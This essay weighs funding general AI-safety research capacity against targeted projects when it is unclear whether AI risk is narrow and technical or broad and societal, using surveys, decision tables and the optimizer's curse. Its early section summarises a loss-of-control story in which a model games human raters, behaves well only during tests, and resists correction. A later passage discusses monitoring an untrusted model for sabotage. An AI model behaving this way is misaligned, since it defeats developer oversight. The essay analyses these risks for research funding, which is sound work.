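# Funding research capacity under uncertainty about AI risk models

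## Risk models, research capacity and portfolios

Some philanthropists and foundations give money to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Part of that money funds specific work, such as a test for deception in AI systems, and part funds research capacity: people, institutions, tools and reserves that can be directed at a problem later. How funders choose between the two depends a good deal on how they expect a catastrophe to happen, and researchers disagree about that.

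Suppose a funder has one grant to make. She thinks a disaster might start inside a single company's AI system, or might spread through markets and governments without any one system being at fault. One applicant wants to find out how AI models hide their goals. Another wants to study what happens to elections once states no longer need taxpayers. A third runs a training programme and doesn't yet know what its graduates will work on. One argument for funding the training programme is that trained people will be useful whichever risk model turns out to be right.

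The funder is uncertain about risk models, which are accounts of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including what would lead to it and where action could prevent it. Her credence in a risk model is the probability she gives it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes several risk models as chains running from a hazard through an event to a harm, but it doesn't assign them probabilities, so the funder has to supply her own.

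### Two ways it could go wrong

In a narrow technical risk model, the harm comes from an AI system that behaves against its developers' intentions, so the remedy lies at or near the developer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main published versions, which fit together into one story. In that story, several companies race to build a system that can plan and act by itself, and none will stop unless the others do. The winner trains its system partly on human ratings, and the system learns that exploiting raters' mistakes earns higher ratings than doing what the company wanted. It also learns to recognize tests and behaves well during them, so the company deploys it. It then gathers resources and resists correction, because both help with almost any goal it might have, and people can no longer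 stop it.

Several measures could break this chain at different points. The company could halt development when its models come close to automating AI research, and Chin puts most of the risk management for this scenario at that early stage. It could give its raters better help in judging the system's output. Outside testers could look for deception before release. If all of that fails, the company could still treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and restricting its access, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes for Google DeepMind. All these measures would take place inside one company or close to it.

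Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that such a system would need. They rated six of the properties, including strategic deception, "weakly plausible". They found that the evidence on autonomous replication was contradictory and that the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) leaned slightly against it. These grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so they can't be read as probabilities. They also cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so they omit more than a year of newer systems.

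In a broad risk model, many actors and institutions contribute to the harm, through conflict, concentration of power or a gradual loss of human influence, and the remedies are spread across society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version. In its scenario, firms replace workers with AI to stay competitive. Labour's share of output, which has stayed near 60% in the US for over a century, shrinks, and households lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to educate or represent their citizens, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Automated police and armies have no officers who might refuse an order. Companies use their new wealth to lobby for policies that further these changes. Eventually people have too few resources to influence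 anything, and possibly too few to live on.

No AI system in this story has to disobey anyone. That is why Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. The places to intervene are different too:

- Statisticians could track AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.
- Legislatures could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue progressively.
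- Governments could build faster and more representative democratic processes.
- Researchers could work out what it would even mean for a whole economy of people and machines to serve human interests.

Some of these remedies shift the problem elsewhere. If the state redistributes AI wealth, citizens keep an income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan. Chin sees little room to act during development, because the hazard in this case is AI that is good at many tasks, which most people want.

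Broad models also differ in whether they need a specific trigger. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline without one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) imagines a world in 2040, already weakened by manipulation, surveillance and unemployment, that collapses after a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Kasirzadeh's proposed remedy is a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as their shared assumption. A funder who doubts that assumption should consider all of these scenarios less likely.

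### Dafoe's perspectives and types of risk

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, offered a finer division into three perspectives on advanced AI.

People who take the superintelligence perspective worry mainly about an AI agent with abilities vastly beyond any human's, especially one that improves itself quickly. They concentrate on the few groups likely to build it, and on those groups' safety expertise and culture.

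In the AI ecology perspective, the world comes to contain many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Together they may outperform humans at strategically important tasks even if no single system dominates. People could lose their economic place without a single moment of takeover.

From the general purpose technology perspective, AI resembles steam power or electricity. Even fairly mundane systems could lower the cost of surveillance, cut labour's share of income or destabilise nuclear deterrence. Dafoe thought that, of the three perspectives, this one was closest to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

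*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes accidents, misuse and structural risk. An accident occurs when an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse occurs when a person uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt politics. Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's circumstances so that even the competent and well-meaning come under pressure to make dangerous choices. The paper's historical example is the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, though historians still argue over how much this mattered. A modern case would be AI that helps one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles. Fear of losing those missiles could push a government to escalate early in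 a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

Changing the behaviour of one person or one system would usually have removed most of the danger in an accident or a misuse, but it would have left a structural risk about as large as before. This difference gives a simple test for identifying structural risk.

Narrow technical models mostly concern accidents seen from the superintelligence perspective, and broad models mostly concern structural risks seen from the other two. The match is loose because the categories can overlap. Dafoe pointed out that someone who fears superintelligence still needs the general purpose technology perspective to foresee the politics and economics of the world in which a superintelligence would appear. Shah and colleagues, who use a similar list of risk areas, warn that their areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned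 system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Participants in the discussion of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* add negligence, which is unintended but hard to call an accident.

In 2018 an Uber test car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. At the time, the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Either a better engineer or a regulator who changed the incentives might have prevented the death.

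It makes more sense to treat "narrow" and "broad" as the two ends of a scale, and to place each scenario by how far from the developer the useful interventions lie. A deceptive model in one laboratory is at the narrow end. An AI-assisted biological attack is somewhere in the middle, since Chin finds both upstream measures, which limit what the design tool can do, and downstream measures, which make a pandemic less likely or less severe. The cases that Uuk and colleagues call passive loss of control are closer to the broad end. In these, people hand over decisions under competitive pressure and later find that they can't oversee them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a still broader possibility, that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

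The funder's credences in the narrow and broad models needn't add up to 100%, because both could be true. Some work is also useful under both models. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication are relevant to misuse as well as loss of control. Shah and colleagues expect that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would give regulators tools they could use to regulate AI.

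### Capacity and targeted projects

Research capacity consists of trained people, institutions, tools, access and money that can be used to study questions that have not yet been chosen, and each of these serves a different purpose.

People are the most obvious part of research capacity, and their disciplines matter. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers, because much of the work in those fields is about how bad outcomes arise without anyone intending them. Institutions keep people together and give their findings some standing. Uuk and colleagues ask for one example, independent evaluators who can revise their methods as models change. Tools and access include computing power, realistic test environments and permission to examine models that companies have not released. The last part is uncommitted money and staff who can tell a good proposal from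 a bad one, since the money is of little use without them.

A targeted project is work funded for a particular result that matters mainly under one risk model, such as a test for whether a model fakes good behaviour during training. Funding a standing team of evaluators who choose their questions each year is funding capacity. Targeted projects can also do damage under a risk model they were not meant for. For example, a system that reliably does what people want will do it for people who intend harm as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment without that side effect is possible in principle.

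Many grants fall between targeted projects and general capacity. For example, a two-year fellowship might admit only people working on one research agenda, such as the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The people it trains can change subject, but they leave with skills, contacts and habits of thought that suit the agenda. Where a grant falls depends on convertibility, the share of capacity's value that survives a move from the work it was built for to other work. If a fellow would contribute 10 units of value inside the agenda and 3 outside it, convertibility is 0.3, and the fellowship is closer to a targeted project than its name suggests. Conversely, an ordinary research grant contains a fair amount of capacity under Dafoe's field-building model of research, which treats the people and connections that a project leaves behind as most of its value.

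### Robust options and diversification

A portfolio is everything that a donor, a funder or a whole field supports, judged together. People who recommend a "portfolio approach" to AI risk may mean either choosing a robust option or diversifying. A robust option is a single option that does some good under every risk model given serious weight, though it need not be the best under any. Diversifying means splitting money among several options, each of which may work under only one risk model. Dafoe was asking for both when he called for a diversified portfolio of expertise that can adapt.

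Invented numbers make the difference plain. Assume, for simplicity, that exactly one of the two models is right.

| Use of the grant | Value if narrow is right | Value if broad is right | Expected value at 50% credence in narrow | Expected value at 70% credence in narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow project | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Broad project | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Half to each project | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
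| Research capacity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Capacity is the robust option here, but splitting the grant does better whichever model is right, so even a very cautious funder should prefer the split. If the value of capacity rises from 4 to 6, capacity beats the split under both models. It also has the highest expected value as long as the funder's credence in the narrow model is between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, one of the targeted projects has a higher expected value. So besides robustness, the funder has to consider the size of the benefit and how uncertain she is between the models.

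The table's row for the split is correct only if half a grant achieves half the result. If returns diminish, so that each further unit of money achieves less than the one before, half a grant achieves more than half the result, and splitting looks better than it does in the table.

### The argument for capacity

Part of the case for the training programme is option value, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known.

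1. The funder is uncertain between risk models.
2. Research capacity helps under each of them.
3. She, or the people she funds, can redirect it as they learn more.
4. It arrives in time to affect the outcome.
5. It does no harm large enough to offset the good.
6. No targeted project is better in expectation.

Therefore funding research capacity should be her default recommendation, meaning advice to follow unless there is a specific reason not to.

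Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. A programme could train people who are useful under both models but can't change course, or people who are useful under only one model at first but retrain quickly. The conclusion also depends on premise 6. With the numbers in the table, the first five premises could all be true and the conclusion would still not follow, because capacity is worth 4 and the better of the two projects is worth at least 5 at any credence.

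## The argument that capacity helps under every risk model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the last chapter, he worries that people understand the strategic situation so poorly that even well-intentioned work could make things worse, and he looks for work that would still be worth doing.

### Bostrom's criteria

Bostrom wants people to concentrate on problems they must solve before superintelligence arrives, since the rest can wait for more capable successors. Among these urgent problems, he prefers those whose solution would help across a wide range of scenarios, which he calls robustly positive-value, and he wants people to pursue them by means that most moral views would accept. The problems should also be elastic, meaning that one extra unit of effort solves them much faster or much more fully. He doesn't prioritize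 encouraging kindness, for example, even though it is about as robustly positive as anything could be, because one more person's effort would barely change how kind the world is unless someone has a breakthrough idea.

Bostrom settles on strategic analysis and capacity building. Strategic analysis is mainly a search for crucial considerations, ideas that would overturn a plan instead of refining it. His talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) gives the example of a hiker working out how much water to pour away to lighten his load, which is an ordinary consideration. If the hiker then finds that the magnet in his compass has come loose, that is a crucial consideration, because he may have been walking in the wrong direction all day.

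Bostrom uses "capacity" to mean a base of supporters who take the long-term future seriously. They can pay for research now and move their money when other priorities become visible. His main example is a network of donors who know about existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of losing humanity's long-term potential for good) and can tell good ways of reducing it from bad ones. He thinks early donors matter especially because they can shape a field's culture before people with more ordinary motives arrive. He would even give up some short-term technical progress to recruit the right people.

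Bostrom also cares whether a field can act on bad news. If a project has spent millions of dollars and years of work on a prototype AI, and then learns that a completely different approach would be a bit safer, he wants its developers to abandon the prototype. He admits that it isn't easy to build institutions that would do this.

Capacity meets his criteria for three reasons. He is fairly confident that more of it is better than less. He thinks a small extra investment makes a relatively large difference. And early gains may compound, for example when a donor recruited this year recruits others next year.

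His confidence that more is better deserves some scrutiny, because Bostrom himself shows how hard it is to be sure of this. In the talk, Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who saves everyone a little time by setting up a mailing list. He thinks she may well have made the world worse in expectation, since the main effect could be slightly faster progress in AI. If the effect of a mailing list is that uncertain, the effect of training several hundred researchers can't be obvious. Bostrom does make an exception for humanity's capacity to deliberate wisely, which he calls "robustly desirable", but he adds that a new crucial consideration could show even this to be a mistake.

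The exception also covers only part of research capacity. Bostrom puts more weight on strengthening people's inclination to use their powers well than on increasing those powers. His argument therefore supports a programme that selects for judgement and concern about the outcome much more than one that trains skilled researchers who will work for whoever pays them.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, a grantmaker's notes on an interview, contains a more practical version of this argument. Bostrom suggested picking capable people instead of promising projects, funding them for two years without prescribing their work, and then evaluating their progress. He also made a case for targeted work. He thought other funders would probably pay for research with near-term uses anyway, so philanthropists should give more to research on problems that would arise only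 with human-level AI, even if those problems were unlikely to exist.

Unlike the claim about direction, the claim about elasticity has become dated. In 2015 Bostrom described AI safety as a field in its early days, when one more donor or researcher could plausibly change a lot. A funder today has to reassess how much the next grant would add.

### Products and fields

Bostrom doesn't explain in much detail how trained people end up reducing risk. Dafoe offered a two-stage account, which he called an asset-decision model. Research first produces assets, which later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat, an activist or an AI researcher. Some assets are technical solutions or strategic insights. Others are less tangible, such as a shared view of the risks or a competent adviser whom a general already trusts.

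Funders can disagree about which assets make research worth paying for. Dafoe describes a "product model", in which a funder pays mainly for answers to specific questions. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because the value of a usable vaccine was obvious in advance. Dafoe thinks many people hold the product model partly because researchers encourage it, since applicants are more likely to win grants if they can tell a concrete story about what their results will do.

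On the field-building model, most of the value of research comes from its effect on the field. People from other disciplines start working on the problem, and people already in the field become more competent. Thoughtful people gain enough standing for others to listen to them. Established groups become able to take on junior researchers, train them and place them in jobs.

Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the research product. For AI safety research, he thought the product mattered more but still accounted for less than half of the value. He gave no data or method for either estimate. He was running a research centre in the field, so he knew it well but also had some reason to rate its by-products highly.

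Even if his figures are right, they don't imply that a funder should stop paying for projects. Dafoe thought that most researchers should still concentrate on producing good research, and he compared this with government funding of basic science. Agencies award grants mainly on the merits of the research, although the policy case for the spending often rests on the trained people, networks and spin-off companies it produces. A funder who accepts the field-building model could likewise choose projects on their merits and count the people they train as part of the return.

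### Nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946

Dafoe's historical example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their consequences helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that avoiding an arms race would require global control. But nobody in 1913 could have written a plan for that control. When governments tried to agree on one in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, espionage, the technical details of making a bomb, public opinion and the rules of the new United Nations.

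It also depended on a few individuals. According to Dafoe, the most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, almost scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly. Because Groves controlled the information that would have contradicted him, he had also been able to spread the mistaken belief that the American monopoly would last a long time.

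Dafoe concludes that a detailed plan written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that trying to write one can still prepare people. In 1945, it would have helped to have experts in many subjects who could adapt what they knew and whom leaders trusted. He expects AI to require an even wider range of expertise, because its technical and political future is harder to predict.

The atomic physicists are a good example, but they support the argument less than they may seem to. International control of nuclear weapons failed even though able experts were available and had produced a serious plan. The physicists had also acquired much of their expertise by building the bomb, a very narrowly targeted project, and their later usefulness as advisers was a by-product. This fits the field-building model very well, but it doesn't show that a donor in the 1930s should have paid for general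 capacity instead of physics.

### What changes when problems become concrete

Dafoe cautioned, however, that the product model fits better as a governance problem becomes clearer, grows more urgent and requires a written solution. In the extreme case of drafting the constitution of an important new institution, the document itself matters a great deal, although Dafoe thought the drafters' unwritten knowledge would still be critical.

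Dafoe wrote this in 2020, and by 2026 the proviso applies to some problems much more than to others. Several narrow technical problems have become fairly concrete. Google DeepMind's researchers have described how a company might monitor a model it doesn't trust, so an applicant can now propose to test whether a particular monitor catches a particular kind of sabotage. Funding that work is more like funding vaccine research than preparing for an unknown diplomatic crisis. But Kulveit and colleagues admitted that no one had a concrete plan for the gradual loss of human influence, so by Dafoe's reasoning it still makes sense to fund finding and training people who might produce one.

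A problem can also become urgent before there is a well-defined question for a project to answer, and there may be no time to train the people who could define one. Dafoe's proviso is of little help in that case, but it is a reason for a funder not to apply his 80% to every grant she considers in 2026. The more precisely someone can state a question, the more of the value is likely to lie in the answer.

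### Robust without being best

Suppose the funder now has a credence of 0.6 in the narrow model and 0.4 in the broad one (these numbers are invented), and that exactly one model is again right. She can fund a technical project, a governance project or general capacity.

| Use of the grant | Value if narrow is right | Value if broad is right | Expected value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
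| Technical project | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance project | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| General capacity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The technical project's expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Regret is the difference between what the best available choice would have achieved and what the funder's choice achieves. If she funds the technical project and the broad model is right, she gets 0 instead of the 10 she would have gotten from the governance project, so her regret is 10. If she funds capacity, her regret is 5 under either model.

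A funder who wants to minimize her worst regret therefore chooses capacity, but one who wants the highest expected value chooses the technical project, even though capacity is robust here. An even split between the two projects would do exactly as well as capacity.

To put the condition generally, let *p* be her credence in the narrow model. Let *T* be the value of the technical project if that model is right, *G* the value of the governance project if the broad model is right, and *C* the value of capacity under either. Capacity has the highest expected value of the three when

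*C* > *pT* and *C* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

With the numbers above, *C* has to exceed 6, meaning capacity must achieve more than 60% of what the right targeted project would have achieved. At a credence of 0.9, it must achieve more than 90%. The requirement is lowest when the two projects have equal expected values, where it is *TG*/(*T* + *G*), or 5 in this case. If capacity is worth less than that, at every credence at least one of the projects beats it.

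If capacity helps more under one model than the other, its expected value also depends on *p*. A training programme whose graduates nearly all go into technical work might be worth 7 under the narrow model and 2 under the broad one. Its expected value would be 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5, the same as before, but the funder would be much worse off if the broad model turned out to be right.

Funding capacity compares better with funding projects for specific risk models when there are many models. With five equally likely models, and a project for each that is worth 10 if its model is right and nothing otherwise, each project has an expected value of 2. Funding capacity is then the better choice if it is worth more than 2 under every model. This is probably the best version of the argument for someone who has no idea how a catastrophe would happen. But it requires capacity to be useful under all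 five models, and a group of people who know a little about five subjects may not be much use in any.

A low maximum regret isn't a sufficient reason to fund capacity, because the regret rule can favor capacity even when its expected value is much lower than a project's. Suppose capacity were worth only 1 under each model. Its maximum regret would be 9, compared with 10 for either project, so the rule would still choose it. But its expected value would be 1, compared with 6 for the technical project, and hardly anyone would recommend funding capacity in that case.

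Dafoe's estimates imply that projects produce capacity too, which complicates the table further. Suppose that 8 of the governance project's 10 units consist of people and connections, with a convertibility of 0.3. The project is then worth 2.4 if the narrow model is right, and its expected value rises from 4 to 5.44. If half of the technical project's value converts at the same rate, its expected value rises to 6.6. Both projects now have a higher expected value than capacity, although capacity still has the lowest maximum regret.

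### Is preferring robustness a mistake?

*Superintelligence 29* was the final session of an online reading group that worked through Bostrom's book in 2014 and 2015. One participant objected there that preferring robustly beneficial work to work that is merely beneficial in expectation sounded like ambiguity aversion, which is usually undesirable.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. Someone who strictly prefers the first urn when red wins is acting as if the second holds fewer than 50 red balls. If she also strictly prefers it when black wins, she is acting as if the second holds fewer than 50 black balls, which is inconsistent because the urn holds 100 balls in total.

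The objection is a problem for the funder. If one unit in the table is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, then by her own credences the technical project lowers that probability by six in a million and capacity lowers it by five. If she chooses capacity because it feels safer, she accepts a higher chance of catastrophe in exchange for a smaller worst-case regret. Another participant in the group asked, in effect, whether robustness was only a rule of thumb for maximising value. If it is, someone has to explain why following it leads to more value than comparing expected values directly.

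Bostrom's own reason was the danger of doing harm, which doesn't depend on aversion to ambiguity. In the table, a project aimed at the wrong risk model achieves nothing. But if the technical project does harm under the broad model, perhaps because better-controlled AI helps a small group keep power, its expected value is 6 minus 0.4 times the harm. Capacity then has the higher expected value once the harm exceeds 2.5 units. This argument doesn't apply to a technical project that would merely be useless under the broad model.

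### The optimizer's curse

The participant who raised the objection also suggested a reply. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate options that aren't robust, and paying attention to robustness would correct for that. The participant found this plausible but pointed out that Bostrom hadn't argued for it.

There is a statistical reason to expect some overestimation even from unbiased people. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006, corrected in 2007), the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that a person who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest will, on average, be disappointed. In the example that *Optimizer's curse* reproduces from their paper, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The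 highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because picking the highest favors estimates with upward errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) applies the idea to everyday life, including the supermarket queue that looked fastest but turned out to be slow.

The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, a chooser finds the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The 2006 paper gave the disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation, so its first readers would have thought the problem faded sooner than it does. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. The highest of ten such estimates averages about 1.54 when all the true values are zero.

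The same effect occurs in companies even when they run randomised trials. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that the effects of experiments selected for launch are often overestimated. A funder comparing grants on AI risk has nothing like a randomised trial for most of them, so her errors are probably much larger.

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before looking at the details, and to move it further the less reliable it is. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, praises Smith and Winkler's use of this kind of Bayesian analysis. In the simplest case the corrected value is

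*m* + *w*(*e* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here *e* is the estimate, *m* is the average value of grants of this general kind, *τ* measures how much the true values of such grants vary, and *σ* measures the typical error in the estimate.

Suppose *m* is 3 and *τ* is 2. The funder estimates the technical project at 6 with a typical error of 4, so *w* is 0.2 and the corrected value is 3.6. She estimates capacity at 5 with a typical error of 2, so *w* is 0.5 and the corrected value is 4. Capacity now has the higher value, and she reached this result by maximising expected value, with no special preference for robustness.

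But if her estimate for capacity is as unreliable as the one for the project, the corrected value for capacity is 3.4, and the project again looks better. With these numbers, the reply to the objection works only if the typical error in the capacity estimate is below about 3.1.

One argument for funding capacity is that it is worth the same under both risk models, so its expected value does not depend on the funder's credences. If her credence in the narrow model should have been 0.4 instead of 0.6, the expected value of the technical project falls from 6 to 4, while capacity stays at 5. Anyone who thinks credences about AI catastrophe are mostly guesswork should count this heavily in capacity's favour.

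That 5 is hard to estimate because the funder has to guess how many trainees would not otherwise have entered the field, how many will stay, how often they will choose a useful question and whether anyone with power will act on the answer. Suppose she multiplies four such guesses, and each could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors all went the same way, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to about 25. With a technical project, she can at least learn within a year or two whether the method works. Bostrom was confident that more capacity is better than less, but a correction for overestimation depends on how well the funder knows how much better it is.

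How she searched also matters. If she picked the most impressive of ten technical projects and compared it with the only training programme that had applied, she has good reason to lower her estimate of the project further. If she also picked the training programme from ten, her estimate of it is likely to be inflated in the same way.

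## What the risk models agree and disagree about funding

So far, the funder's credence in the narrow model has been an invented number. Surveys of researchers can't provide a reliable one, but they show how much informed people disagree about which catastrophe to expect.

### How researchers spread their credence

In August 2020, a small team surveyed AI safety and governance researchers. They wrote to 135 people, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

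On average, they gave 16% to a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, 16% to many systems that learn to seek influence during training, and 18% to systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. They gave 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to unlisted scenarios. The average credence in a narrow technical model was therefore about 32%, or about 50% if pursuing easily measured goals counts as a technical failure rather than as society setting bad targets.

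Individual answers were often far from these averages. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

This low confidence supports premise 1, that the funder is uncertain. But if she averages her advisers' opinions, she can end up more uncertain than any of them. Suppose half her advisers put 90% on the narrow model and the other half put 10% on it. The average is 50%, so if each targeted project is worth 10 under its own model, capacity only has to be worth more than 5 to beat both. Each adviser, using their own credence, would say it has to be worth more than 9.

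Interviews from a few years later suggest a similar range of views. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewees most often described a takeover by unaligned AI, but some emphasized instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

A larger and more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe (more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy) by late 2030. Assuming no new safeguards, their average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for centralization of power and about 17% for misalignment. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, these fell to 12%,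 12%, 11% and 9%.

Converting these figures into credences in the narrow and broad models would be a mistake. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe here but would not threaten humanity's future. The dangerous capabilities category includes both deception by AI systems and help with building weapons, so it belongs partly to each model. The 95% intervals also overlap considerably (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for centralization of power).

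The experts also named their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%.

A February 2026 survey of 59 attendees at a summit for people who work on existential risk asked about money more directly. Forty-three wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI takeover, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three sub-fields that most needed significantly more money, which placed it tenth of 14.

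A commenter on the published results objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and then given them memos arguing for the result that came out. The answers also don't show how likely respondents think each catastrophe is, because someone who thinks misalignment is the most likely one might still vote to move money elsewhere if she thinks other funders already cover it.

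### What each position would fund

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Electric motors did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories had to be redesigned around them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about people and organizations using AI for crime, surveillance or the ordinary pursuit of profit. Their risk model is broad, although they doubt that the damage would be existential.

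They would put most defences downstream of the AI model, close to where an attack does its damage. For example, a model can't detect whether a persuasive email it is asked to write will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would rather fund better email filters and safer browsers. They would also screen orders for materials that could go into bioweapons, and help software developers use AI to find vulnerabilities in their own code. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put more emphasis on developers of general-purpose AI. For nearly all of the risks, they rated these developers, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible.

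*AI 2027*, published the same month by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research and progress then speeds up sharply. Kokotajlo and his coauthors are closer to the narrow model. They expect most methods of controlling AI to fail as systems become much more capable than people, so they think solving alignment itself is extremely important.

In November 2025, members of both camps jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement. It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

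The table adds the gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, whose funding proposals are the furthest from computer science.

| Area | Normal technology | AI 2027 | Gradual disempowerment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of critical systems and decisions | Yes | Yes, until AI is shown to be safe enough | Yes, mostly as a stopgap | All three |
| Audits, transparency, whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Not among its proposals | Two |
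| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Not among its proposals | Two |
| Monitoring | How people use AI and where it fails | What new systems can do inside companies | How much influence people still have | Mostly in name |
| Alignment research | Useful alongside other defences | Essential for the most capable AI | Extended to whole societies | Mostly in name |
| Spreading AI through the economy | Encourage it | Generally good | Limit it in some areas | Two, against the third |

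All three agree only on human control, which governments would have to secure mainly through rules. The next two rows are more useful to a funder of research capacity, since she can help train auditors and government experts. So premise 2, that capacity helps under each model, is fairly well supported for people who can inspect AI systems and report what they find, but less well supported for a generic supply of "AI researchers".

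Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the joint statement, calling funding for research on AI risks and technical expertise in government "no regret" policies, which would help even if their own view of AI is wrong. Watney argues similarly in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that governments can build capacity without accepting that AI will take off quickly, just as people buy fire extinguishers without expecting their houses to burn down. These endorsements count for more than praise from people who already expect catastrophe.

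Still, a measure that sounds harmless may do harm. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh warns that some proposals look great until someone traces their effects through a concrete scenario. Most staff at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tentatively share his views.

The last row of the table is a good test case because it shows a disagreement between two broad models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help AI spread and to adopt it themselves at a measured pace. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this kind of adoption would make states less dependent on their citizens. A fellowship that places AI specialists in government might help under one model and do damage under the other, depending on whether the fellows mainly buy AI systems or oversee them.

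The agreement may also expire. The joint statement in Asterisk mostly concerns the next few years. It rests on the shared belief that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. At the time, three of the *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. If they are right, someone who starts a five-year training programme in 2026 could finish after the period the agreement covers.

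### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

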